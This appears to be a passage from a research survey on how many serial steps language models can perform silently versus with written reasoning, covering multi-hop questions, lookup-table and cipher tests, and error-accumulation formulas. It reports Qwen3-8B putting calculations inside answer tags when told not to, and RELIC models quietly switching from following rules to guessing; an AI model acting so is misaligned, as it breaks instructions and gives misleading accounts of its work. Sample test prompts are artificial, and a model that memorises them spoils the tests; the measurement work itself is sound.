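Newer models' scores on four-hop questions can look much better than those Greenblatt reported. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-hop questions, each with four possible answers, and tested models on them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 |
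| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 |

Random guessing gets 25% of these questions right. If we assume that models guess at random on the questions they can't answer, GPT-5.4 could answer about 32% of the questions without a chain of thought and Sonnet 4.6 about 41%. Both rates are still far above the near-zero results on Greenblatt's four-hop questions.

But the answer options let a model skip steps. One question asks which party was founded a certain number of years before 1968 in the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. The number of years is the number of ways to choose a three-person committee from seven people, which is 35. The options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. Since all four are Irish, a model doesn't need to know who wrote the play or where he came from. Even without the options, the longest chain has only three lookups, because the committee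 calculation doesn't depend on the author.

Without answer options, GPT-5.4 gave the exact expected answer 22.9% of the time when answering directly and 27.1% with a chain of thought. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 20.7% to 14.8%. This scoring counts correct answers as wrong if they are worded slightly differently, which may be why a chain of thought seemed to help GPT-5.4 so little and even to hurt Sonnet 4.6.

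Gu and colleagues also tested each hop separately. When models got all four single hops right, they answered about 60% of the full questions without a chain of thought, and writing one out added 21.9 points. When they got three of the four hops wrong, writing out a chain of thought added nothing. Writing helps a model combine facts it already knows, so a tester who includes many facts it doesn't know will underestimate how much the model depends on writing.

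### The trial of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 Rohan Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. He told both models not to reason and to begin the answer with their first token. He ran each prompt at least 20 times on each model, collecting 540 replies per model. OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens for every reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

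The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. In the longest version, the model has to identify Albert Einstein's birthplace, the longest river through that city, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, and the inventor the capital's international airport is named after. It then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made each shorter version by stating one more of the intermediate places.

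| The question starts from | Lookups left | Astra | Sol | Replies per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The lookups here include counting the letters. Subramani wasn't sure of his hop counts and thought the labels on his charts might be one too low. He puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at about two or three.

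Shortening a question like this is useful because the last steps stay the same. If Astra always gets from Belgrade to the element but usually fails when it starts from Einstein's birthplace, missing knowledge about the inventor or the element can't explain the failures. The facts in the earlier steps are well known, so the extra length is a plausible cause.

The steps don't all affect the rate equally, however. Going from Ulm to the Danube made little difference, and with 50 replies each, 62% and 70% could easily reflect the same true rate. Writers often introduce Ulm as a city on the Danube, so this step may need hardly any separate work. Having to find Ulm from Einstein lowered the rate by 42 points, although his birthplace is probably the most famous fact in the chain.

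The question also breaks the rule about common answers. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that understands the question but can't follow the chain can guess from about seven likely elements. Such guesses would be right about 14% of the time. Astra scored 20% on the longest version, or four correct replies out of 20, which is no evidence that it ever completed all six lookups. Its scores on the shorter versions are too high to come from guesses spread over seven elements, but a model could also score well by guessing one element often if that element happened to be right.

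Sol scored 0% to 4% on the three longer versions, below the rate for random guessing, so it seems to have kept giving the same few wrong answers. Repeating a prompt 50 times measures how reliably a model answers that prompt, but not how well it would answer other questions of the same length. Error bars for the table would show only the uncertainty about the prompts tested. To estimate how well a model does on other questions, a tester needs many different ones. Subramani had 24, which he picked by hand, and he published the results without error bars.

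Another pair of prompts asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a certain grain. One version identifies the grain as the one used to make sake. The other describes Japan's flag and asks the model to go from the country to its national drink and then to the grain. Astra got both right every time, while Sol scored 0% and 5%. The extra steps apparently didn't lower Astra's accuracy, but a model could go straight from Japan to the grain without identifying the drink. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps in some questions but considers this unlikely for most.

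He at first suspected that Astra scored highly on other tests because the questions were in its training data. He largely dropped this idea after the trial, because he had just made up many of the prompts himself. Hidden reasoning is also an unlikely explanation. People who know the facts could answer the factual questions within two minutes, so a model that was secretly writing out its steps should rarely fail them. But Astra failed the longest version of the airport question 16 times out of 20, and both models failed every time on a prompt that involved a cipher.

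The trial may understate what Astra can do because the airport and physicist prompts contain no worked examples, filler or repeated questions. Filler alone nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions. Greenblatt has published the code that generates his dataset, so a tester could give Astra hundreds of new three-hop and four-hop questions, with a guessing rate below 5%, and compare the results directly with those of the earlier models.

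## Testing with repeated functions and lookup tables

When Astra failed on the longest version of Subramani's airport question, the cause could have been the number of steps or one fact that was hard to recall. A tester can rule out the second cause by putting everything the model needs in the prompt. For example, the prompt can list links such as "wheel → candy" and "candy → river", and the tester can ask where three lookups from "wheel" lead. Every step is then about equally hard, and the tester can set the number of steps by changing one word of the question. A program can write a new table for every question, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

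*Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) defines the task with a prompt that lists key-value pairs in any order. Each key appears at most once, so the pairs define a function f. The correct answer after n hops from a start q is fⁿ(q), or f applied n times. For three hops, that is f(f(f(q))).

### Building a table without shortcuts

Choosing each value in a table at random makes long questions easier to guess, because different keys often lead to the same value and paths that meet never separate again. In a table with 100 items, only about 63 are still possible answers after one lookup, and about 31 after four. A model can then beat the guessing rate by favoring items that many paths lead to.

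A safer lookup table arranges all the items in one random ring and pairs each item with the next. Each item then appears once as a key and once as a value, and every item is equally likely to be the answer. The ring has to be much longer than the number of lookups, because 38 lookups around a ring of 40 items end in the same place as two steps backward.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) instead uses many separate chains, with a first pointer that selects one. This also prevents paths from meeting, but the last item of a chain never appears as a key. The chains should therefore be longer than the longest question, because otherwise a model can guess among the few items at the ends.

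A full test could go like this:

- Choose 40 common words that are one token each, arrange them in a random ring, and print the 40 links in shuffled order. If the links were in ring order, the answer would always be a fixed number of lines below the start.
- Pick the start at random and name it after the table, so that the model can't begin to follow the path while it reads.
- Write at least 100 tables for each number of lookups from 1 to 12. With 100 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way.
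- Ask each question again with the same table and a different start. The right answer always changes, so a model that prefers certain words will rarely get both right.
- Note where each wrong answer lies on the ring. If the question asks for six lookups and the model often gives the item reached after four, it has probably stopped early. Wrong answers scattered around the ring suggest guessing.
- Plot accuracy against the number of lookups, for a plain prompt and for one with repeats.

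If a model gets each lookup right 90% of the time, its accuracy should fall gradually, to 81% after two lookups, 66% after four and 43% after eight. If it runs out of layers, its accuracy should stay high and then drop suddenly to the guessing rate. The number of lookups it completes before the drop can be larger than the number of serial rounds it performs, since a model that merges lookups by doubling could do eight in three rounds.

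### Greenblatt's tables

Greenblatt tried something close to this with Claude Opus 4.5, using his multi-hop questions. For each hop, he gave the model a table of all the possible entries, such as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for each year. Opus 4.5 got perfect scores on two and three hops. It also answered more than 75% of the four-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought when the prompt included repeats, but was near chance on them when it had to recall the entries from memory.

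One likely reason tables are so much easier than memory is that a lookup in the prompt is simple string matching. Attention can do it in any layer that has a suitable attention head, whereas recall depends on which layers store the fact. A name is also written the same way as a value in one table and as a key in the next, whereas the model's memory may represent it differently in those two roles. Finally, a table makes an obscure fact as easy to find as a famous one.

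The result helps explain why models fail at four hops with natural facts. Opus 4.5 evidently has enough layers for four of the simplest lookups. If it fails from memory because it runs out of layers, recall must use more layers per hop than these lookups do.

The result doesn't show that the model performed four serial steps, though. Greenblatt repeated the tables as well as the question, which gives a model enough room to merge hops by doubling. His tables also held true facts, so stored knowledge could have helped a little. And each hop had its own table, so the model didn't have to track how many lookups it had done, as it would with a repeated function that uses the same table every time. A random ring with a single copy of the table would be a stricter test on all three counts.

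### What a model has to see in training

Yao and colleagues studied how models learn to do chained lookups. They trained small models from scratch, using the 12-layer GPT-2 design, on invented facts about 500 people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". There were 20 relations, including instructor, teacher and advisor. The training text included every fact and some of the possible questions with their answers, and the researchers tested the models on the remaining questions. These models had to store the table in their weights, but they still had to answer without writing out any steps.

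The table below shows the smallest amount of training data tested that gave over 80% accuracy. Each question starts with one of 100 people and uses one of 20 relations at each hop, which determines the number of possible questions.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
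| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop required ten times as much data. A model trained on half of the two million four-hop questions scored only 6.3%. The data requirement grows because there are more combinations of relations, not because each chain contains more facts. When every four-hop question began with the same two relations, 20,000 examples were enough, although each question still joined four facts.

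Training the model on easier questions first helped a great deal. After training on 132,000 questions with two or three hops, it learned four hops from 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing the same easier questions with the four-hop ones from the start helped much less.

The evidence that layers must grow in step with hops is thinner. In a preliminary experiment on a smaller set of facts, the researchers varied the number of layers:

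| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The models needed three, four and five layers to get above 90%, which looks like one more layer per hop. But they needed only three, four and four by the 80% standard that Yao and colleagues used for training data. Three data points are hardly enough to distinguish linear growth from logarithmic growth. The shallow models also got only as much data as a 12-layer model needs, so some might have succeeded with more.

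Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some sets of relations, a model that does k hops needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits per number, d is the model's width and H is its number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the choice of where to attend doesn't depend on the person the question starts from. The bound is linear in k, but it is very weak at realistic sizes. For a model with GPT-2's width of 768 and 12 heads, and 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million. The theorem would therefore allow a single layer to do a million hops, and it can't explain why three layers failed at four.

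In theory, transformers can also use far fewer than one layer per hop. The doubling construction by Sanford and colleagues needs only about log₂ k layers for k hops. Learning such a method seems to be the hard part. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a task that applies k functions in a row to one of N items. A transformer with a number of layers proportional to log k can do this, and on the order of N × k examples contain enough information to identify the functions. But the paper proves that a broad class of learning methods, which theorists use as a stand-in for ordinary training, needs either data or computation that grows exponentially with k.

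A large model may therefore fail a 12-lookup test even if it has far more layers than the test requires. To pass, it would also need training that rewarded chained lookups often enough, preferably starting with short chains.

### Long runs with a written chain

When a model can write out its steps, a test can measure how long it goes without a mistake rather than how many steps fit into its layers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task for this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. The model then gets a list of words and must look up and add their values. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so the researchers attribute failures to execution.

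They searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time in one reply. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four words without a chain of thought, and none of the models they tested this way managed more than six. With reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Words in one reply |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
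| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

These models are all from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with stronger ones. DeepSeek-R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, so the ratio between their results is more useful than the record.

The failure without a chain of thought doesn't measure serial depth, because no lookup depends on another and a network can add many numbers in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. DeepSeek-V3 probably failed at four words because it finds exact arithmetic hard without writing out the steps. Sinha and colleagues also tried a more serial version, in which each word stands for a 2 × 2 matrix and the model has to multiply the matrices in order. Without a chain of thought, the models couldn't multiply even two. But multiplying two such matrices already takes eight multiplications and four additions. That first step is much harder than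 the first step in a ring of words, and too hard for this version to show how many steps a model can do silently.

Qwen3-8B wasn't supposed to write out its work, but it sometimes put a whole calculation, such as "39 + 51 = 90", inside its answer tags. The researchers marked these replies wrong.

Newer tests have had mixed results. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, September 2026) reported a test based on MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. MD5 updates four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds, and each round needs the numbers from the round before. The open model gpt-oss-120b had software tools for the arithmetic, but it had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy the numbers correctly from one call to the next. On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those fingerprints were correct. Another 71 runs produced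 none, although some of those were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

About a third of the calls only fetch constants that depend on the round number, so the chain of dependent calls is closer to 130 than 196. That is still long, and there is no known way to guess the result. Success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, even though the calls and their results remained.

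Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, found that models could reliably follow far fewer steps. They gave 15 models step-by-step arithmetic procedures and let them reason at length. Average accuracy fell from 63% with five steps to 20% with 95. It also fell by 24 points when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights, so the average combines very different abilities. The procedures also included long decimals, divisions by zero and results too large for the software to represent, so some of the decline may come from the arithmetic getting harder as the procedure goes on.

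Stronger models still lose accuracy on longer chains. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions that link facts across supplied documents. All six got every two-lookup question right when the evidence was easy to find. When the evidence was buried, Anthropic's Fable got 68% of four-lookup questions and 71% of five-lookup questions right. The set had only 41 questions, and a model may need fewer lookups than the designers intended. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested a very different task, writing programs that simulate mechanical events in 3D. It reports that GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The drop was much smaller when the model worked through OpenAI's coding software.

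### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and are never corrected later, then the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 7 steps |
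| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the number of steps. A model with per-step accuracy p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows ten times as many steps, though the gain on a short test looks like less than one percentage point. By this formula, GPT-5's 2,176 steps correspond to about one error in 9,750 steps, and the MD5 runs that finished correspond to one error in about 400 calls.

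These conversions are only as good as the assumption of independence, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pⁿ as no more than a baseline. It gives a more general formula,

Sₙ = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ),

where λₜ is the chance that the first failure happens at step t, given that none has happened before. The simple formula is the special case in which λ never changes.

Accuracy can fall as the text gets longer. Sinha and colleagues also ran their task as a conversation, with one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own. When these were all correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. The largest models they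 tried stayed almost perfect.

The more errors the researchers put into the history, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward doesn't explain the drop. Without reasoning, even the largest models became more likely to make new mistakes after seeing old ones. The researchers' explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh and their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

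When a single mistake is fatal, mistakes that make later mistakes more likely don't cause long chains to fail faster than pⁿ, because the run has already failed at the first one. A tester who calculates p from all the steps, including those after a mistake, will underestimate how many runs are flawless. The effect of one mistake on later steps matters when a model could otherwise recover. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) attributes a steep decline in success to persistent errors. Across 23,392 runs by AI agents, average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 50% on long ones. That explanation is plausible for tasks that allow recovery, but success was no lower on very long tasks, at 52%.

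Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that a single counting error can persist. Qwen3-8B numbered a series of records and made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps of an unaltered run. When Serval added 10 to one number in the model's own history, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct number came before each new record, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs.

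Steps also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors concentrate on a few hard steps, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes a formula with one error rate for key decisions and a much lower one for everything else. Suppose a 100-step task has five hard steps, each with 90% accuracy, and 95 easy ones, each with 99.99%. A model will finish it without error 58% of the time. If we extrapolate from that rate as though all steps were equally hard, we predict 0.5% success at 1,000 steps. But if the longer task still has only five hard steps, the true rate is 53%. Extrapolation is safer for a ring of words because every lookup is of the same kind.

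Averages over different models can mislead in the same direction. Panda and colleagues found that accuracy averaged 63% at five steps and 20% at 95, but pⁿ fitted to the five-step result predicts about 0.015% at 95. A mix of models could produce this gap even if each one followed pⁿ. If half the models had 99% accuracy per step and the other half 80%, the average would be 64% at five steps and 19% at 95. A tester should therefore fit the curve for each model separately.

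Finally, outside help can correct errors before they affect later steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. It gave each move to a separate model call and took repeated votes on the answer. The result shows high reliability, but the puzzle isn't a good test of serial computation. The prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives models the rule that the disk to move at step n follows from the binary digits of n, so identifying that disk doesn't require working out the earlier moves.

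### When more writing does not help

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Stanford researchers Dai and Fan asked 126 versions of language models to count the items in lists like "a, a, a, a". They lengthened the lists until a model's average error reached 5% of the length. Models typically counted perfectly up to some point and then failed abruptly, often answering with a round number such as 500 or 1,000. Gemma 3 27B made its first mistake at 27 items. Every model's limit was far below the length of text it can accept, and a longer chain of thought doesn't seem to remove the limit.

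Reasoning versions of the same models often used several times as many tokens but counted only a little further, and some did worse. Dai and Fan conclude that a model has a limited number of internal states for counting, like fingers, and that writing can't restore a count the model lost while reading. They also say that current models can't reliably follow simple rules in general.

The narrower conclusion fits the data, but the general one goes too far. Serval's much smaller model counted 400 records in a row without error when it wrote each number beside a distinct record. The items in Dai and Fan's lists are identical, so a chain of thought cannot distinguish the 61st "a" from the 62nd. The limit may come from locating unmarked items rather than from applying a rule many times. A network can also count in parallel, so these limits do not measure numbers of serial steps. Every entry in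 a lookup table has its own key, so a model that writes out each result can use it to find the next entry.

Models may also stop following the steps before they reach any such limit. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues gave models a grammar of up to 500 rules and asked whether the grammar could produce a given string of up to 50 symbols. Harder problems require longer derivations, but the reasoning models wrote fewer tokens as the problems got harder, and accuracy fell to near chance on the larger grammars. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they saw models switch from working through the rules to guessing. They tested OpenAI's models in April and May 2025, so newer models may persist for longer.

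A tester who lets a model write out its reasoning should therefore plot the length of that reasoning alongside the model's accuracy. If the reasoning stops getting longer as the task requires more lookups, the model has probably stopped following the procedure, and pⁿ is the wrong formula for its errors.

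## Testing with ciphers

In a lookup-table test, every key and value is in the prompt and only the path is hidden. A cipher hides the text itself, so a model has to decode a word before using it. This makes ciphers an obvious way to test work on hidden inputs, but most of the skills that decoding requires have little to do with serial depth.

### Four parts of one task

Suppose a prompt shows one encoded word with its meaning, then gives another encoded word and asks for its opposite. The model has to do all of the following:

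- **Split tokens into letters.** The model receives "fgnl" as one or more token numbers that don't show the spelling, so it has to recall which letters each token contains.
- **Find the rule**, unless the prompt states it.
- **Apply the rule** to each letter.
- **Write or use the result**, here by joining the letters into a word and recalling its opposite.

A single score can't show which of these four stages a model failed at. A tester can make the first stage much easier by putting spaces between the letters, and can remove the second by stating the rule.

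A network can learn to find a cipher's rule in parallel. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer to solve newspaper cryptograms, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. The network reads the whole text and outputs all the letters in one forward pass. It solved roughly 95% of texts of about 150 characters or more without any errors. It often made five or more errors on texts under 30 characters, but in theory such short cryptograms have no unique solution. Its early layers relied more on letter frequencies, and its later layers formed words.

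ALICE was trained only on this task, and general models may lack the skill even though they have more layers. In *Rashid* (2026), a language model failed to undo an unknown letter substitution when the original text's language was also unknown. It consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French.

Models also guess some shifts more often than others. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models which shift had produced various strings of random letters. Each model clearly favored some shifts, even though the strings contained no evidence for any of them. A tester who happens to use one of those shifts may mistake the model's default guess for a sign that the model has found the rule, so it is safer to use all 25 shifts equally often.

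### Ciphers that only look serial

A shift cipher requires no more depth for a 1,000-letter message than for a four-letter one, though a longer message gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

One could try to make the cipher serial by letting each shift depend on the previous letter of the original message. Number the letters from 0 for a to 25 for z, and write p(i) for the original letters and c(i) for the encoded ones. The sender adds each letter to the one before it, starting from a key k, and takes the remainder after dividing by 26. With k = 3, "stay" becomes "vlty". The receiver decodes with

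p(i) = c(i) − p(i−1),

which seems to require every earlier letter first. But we can substitute the formula into itself:

- p(1) = c(1) − k
- p(2) = c(2) − c(1) + k
- p(3) = c(3) − c(2) + c(1) − k
- p(4) = c(4) − c(3) + c(2) − c(1) + k

For the last letter of "vlty", this gives 24 − 19 + 11 − 21 + 3 = −2, which is 24 modulo 26, or y. Each original letter is therefore an alternating sum of letters in the prompt. A network can add the letters in alternate positions, subtract the others and take the remainder, without first decoding the earlier letters.

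The order of the steps matters in this cipher. Starting from 3, subtracting the current value from 21 and then from 11 gives 19, while the reverse order gives 13. Even so, a shallow circuit can compute the cipher. He and colleagues list the word problems of all solvable groups among the tasks that shallow circuits can do. A solvable group is one that can be broken down in stages into groups where order doesn't matter. Here a network can first work out which letters get a minus sign and then add everything up.

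A more serial cipher could keep five objects in a hidden order. Each encoded letter would rearrange them by its own even permutation, and the object then in front would set the shift for the next letter. If the permutations generate A₅, decoding the last letter requires the running product from the A₅ task. Multiplying the permutations in pairs would still shorten 20 steps to about five rounds.

The same method works whenever the hidden state has few possible values, because a network can tabulate which state follows each one. A cipher would require about one step per letter only if its state were too large to tabulate and its update had no known shortcut, as with the scrambling of 128 bits in MD5.

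The tester should also ask only for the last letter, since each letter the model writes may be what it needs to decode the next one.

### GPT-4 and the shift cipher

The best-known results come from Prabhakar and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. They used seven-letter words that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into two tokens, and encoded them with every shift from 1 to 25. Each prompt stated the shift and gave one worked example, so the models didn't have to find the rule.

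Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. When it decoded one letter per line, it averaged 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. But it also wrote out its steps for that task, so the result doesn't show that it could do the arithmetic silently.

The zeros are weak evidence that GPT-4 lacks depth. When it writes "f -> s" in its chain, it works out the "s" without writing any smaller steps, so one forward pass is often deep enough to decode one letter. To answer immediately, the model has to decode three or four letters at once and combine them into a token. It also has to recall how the encoded tokens are spelled, whereas a chain puts each letter on its own line. GPT-4 may not have learned to do these things together, because it had probably had little practice.

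Prabhakar and colleagues identify three factors that affect accuracy when the model writes a chain:

- **Probability.** Models do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of common words such as "mariner" but only 26% of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw". At a shift of 4, it decoded 53% and 8%.
- **Memorization.** Models do better on shifts that are common on the internet, which explains the jump at 13.
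- **Noisy reasoning.** Accuracy falls as the shift grows to 12 and recovers toward 25, as if the model moved along the alphabet in the shorter direction and could slip at each place.

Each of the three factors had a clear effect in a statistical model that included them all (p < 10⁻¹⁵). GPT-4's errors also fit the idea that it can shift letters in either direction. With a shift of 20, for example, it often decoded a letter as if the shift were 6, which is what happens if it moves the right distance in the wrong direction.

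The researchers count a shift of n as the smaller of n and 26 − n implicit steps. But accuracy alone can't show that the layers move one place at a time. There are only 650 combinations of letter and shift, so a network could instead store them all in a table and be less reliable on entries it had seen less often. The researchers account for how common each shift is, but not for how often a model has seen two particular letters paired.

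Probability also affects how much we can learn from a correct answer. GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers for common words at a shift of 13, and 55 of them followed a chain with at least one wrong letter. If the chain gives S, T, A and Z, the model may still answer "stay" because "staz" is not a word. This kind of correction causes errors when the right answer is nonsense. At a shift of 4, GPT-4's chain had every letter right for 21 nonsense strings, but its final answer was wrong for 14 of them.

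In another test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to think about each letter but write an asterisk in its place. Its accuracy was about as low as without a chain of thought. This result may not hold for the later models that benefit from filler.

### Familiar text in CipherBank

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on finding a rule as well as applying it. It used nine ciphers to encode 262 short texts, such as a sentence giving someone's date of birth and passport number. In each prompt, the model got three encoded texts with their originals and had to decode a fourth, and only a perfect match counted as correct.

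Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall with 45%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 41% and DeepSeek-R1 with 26%. The table gives the percentage of texts these models decoded correctly for five of the ciphers.

| Cipher | Rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | every letter moves 13 places | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 |
| Reverse | the text runs backward | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 |
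| SwapPairs | neighboring characters trade places | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 |
| Vigenère | a keyword sets a repeating series of shifts | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| DualAvgCode | each letter becomes a pair that averages to it | 5.0 | 50.4 | 24.1 |

All five ciphers take few serial steps to decode once the rule and any keyword are known. In SwapPairs, each character moves by one place, and in a Vigenère cipher, each letter can be decoded using only its own shift. R1 got 73% on one of these ciphers and almost nothing on two others. Serial depth can't explain this difference, especially since R1 can reason at length in writing.

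Telling the models which cipher they faced helped separate finding the rule from applying it. R1's score rose by 31.8 points and o1-mini's by 14.5, while Claude's rose by only 5.3. R1 evidently had much of its trouble finding the rule. The hint did not give the models the whole rule, since they still had to work out the key.

The models also often replaced a word with a synonym, which no letter-by-letter method would do, so they probably decoded part of the text and guessed the rest from context. Li, Pei and colleagues checked this by adding noise to the 40 most predictable texts. Claude's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. The noise doesn't change the rule or the number of steps, so much of the original score came from the familiarity of the text. A test of decoding should therefore use random letters, or at least report scores on them alongside scores on ordinary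 sentences.

Most models also did worse on longer texts. For o1-mini, accuracy fell from 34% on texts averaging 70 characters to 17% on those averaging 182. If the model had made independent errors at the same rate per character in both groups, its accuracy would have fallen further, to about 6%. The decline is therefore not evidence that longer texts need more serial steps.

CipherBank tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Models from 2026 can do much harder cryptographic work when they are free to reason. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) asks models to find attacks on ciphers, hash functions and similar designs, most of them entries in competitions for official standards. According to the main result, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), five models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, broke 65% to 86% of the designs with known practical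 breaks. They also broke between 6 and 12 full-strength designs with no known practical break. The models had probably memorized some of the known breaks. As a control, the researchers included a design whose efficient attack appeared after the models' training data ended, and no model reproduced that attack.

These results show that strong models can find and apply much more complicated rules than a shift or an average. They don't show how much of this a model can do without writing, because a model can write out many steps while devising and carrying out an attack.

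### Sentences with swapped words

Ciphers can also replace whole words, which avoids the problem of spelling. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave models 20 worked examples of an ordinary task, such as judging whether a product review was positive, and then a new case. They swapped some tokens in both the examples and the new case for unrelated ones. In the reversible version, "school" might always become "apple". In the irreversible version, "school" became a random token each time it appeared, so there was no rule to find.

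The model gives only a short answer, such as "positive", and never writes out the decoded text. If it is more accurate when the swaps are reversible, it must have used their consistency. The table shows this gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative text) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon (positive or negative reviews) | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
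| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The gap is small but fairly consistent. On the Amazon reviews, it grew to 10.1 points for Llama when the prompt had 50 examples. It was no larger for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights than with 8 billion.

However, a model could gain from consistent swaps without decoding anything. If "today" always replaces "love", then "today" will appear mostly in positive reviews, and the model can learn to associate it with them without connecting it to "love". The researchers made this easier by choosing examples that contained the swapped words from the new case. This shortcut could explain why the gaps in the table are most consistent on the two sentiment tasks. It's a poor explanation for Qwen's gain of 9.5 points on HellaSwag, where a single word is rarely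 enough to identify the answer.

Fang and colleagues also looked for decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to vectors from earlier layers, to see how the model ranked possible next words just before each swapped word. At first, the original word ranked above its replacement. After enough examples with reversible swaps, the replacement ranked higher in the deeper layers. Irreversible swaps produced no such trend.

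They take this as a sign that the model was starting to understand the cipher, and describe the evidence as promising but weak. One reason for caution is that a consistent replacement also appears many times in the prompt, and language models tend to predict words that appeared recently. The test also measures whether the model predicts "apple" where "school" would fit, which is closer to encoding than decoding. Stronger evidence would be a vector for "school" that appears after the model reads "apple" and affects its answer.

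### The letter-pair cipher

One prompt in the trial of GPT-6 Astra was a cipher on which both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0 out of 20 without a chain of thought. The prompt shows that "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" means "Think step by step", and asks the model to decode

oyekaijzdf aaptcg suaokybhai ouow aqht mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz

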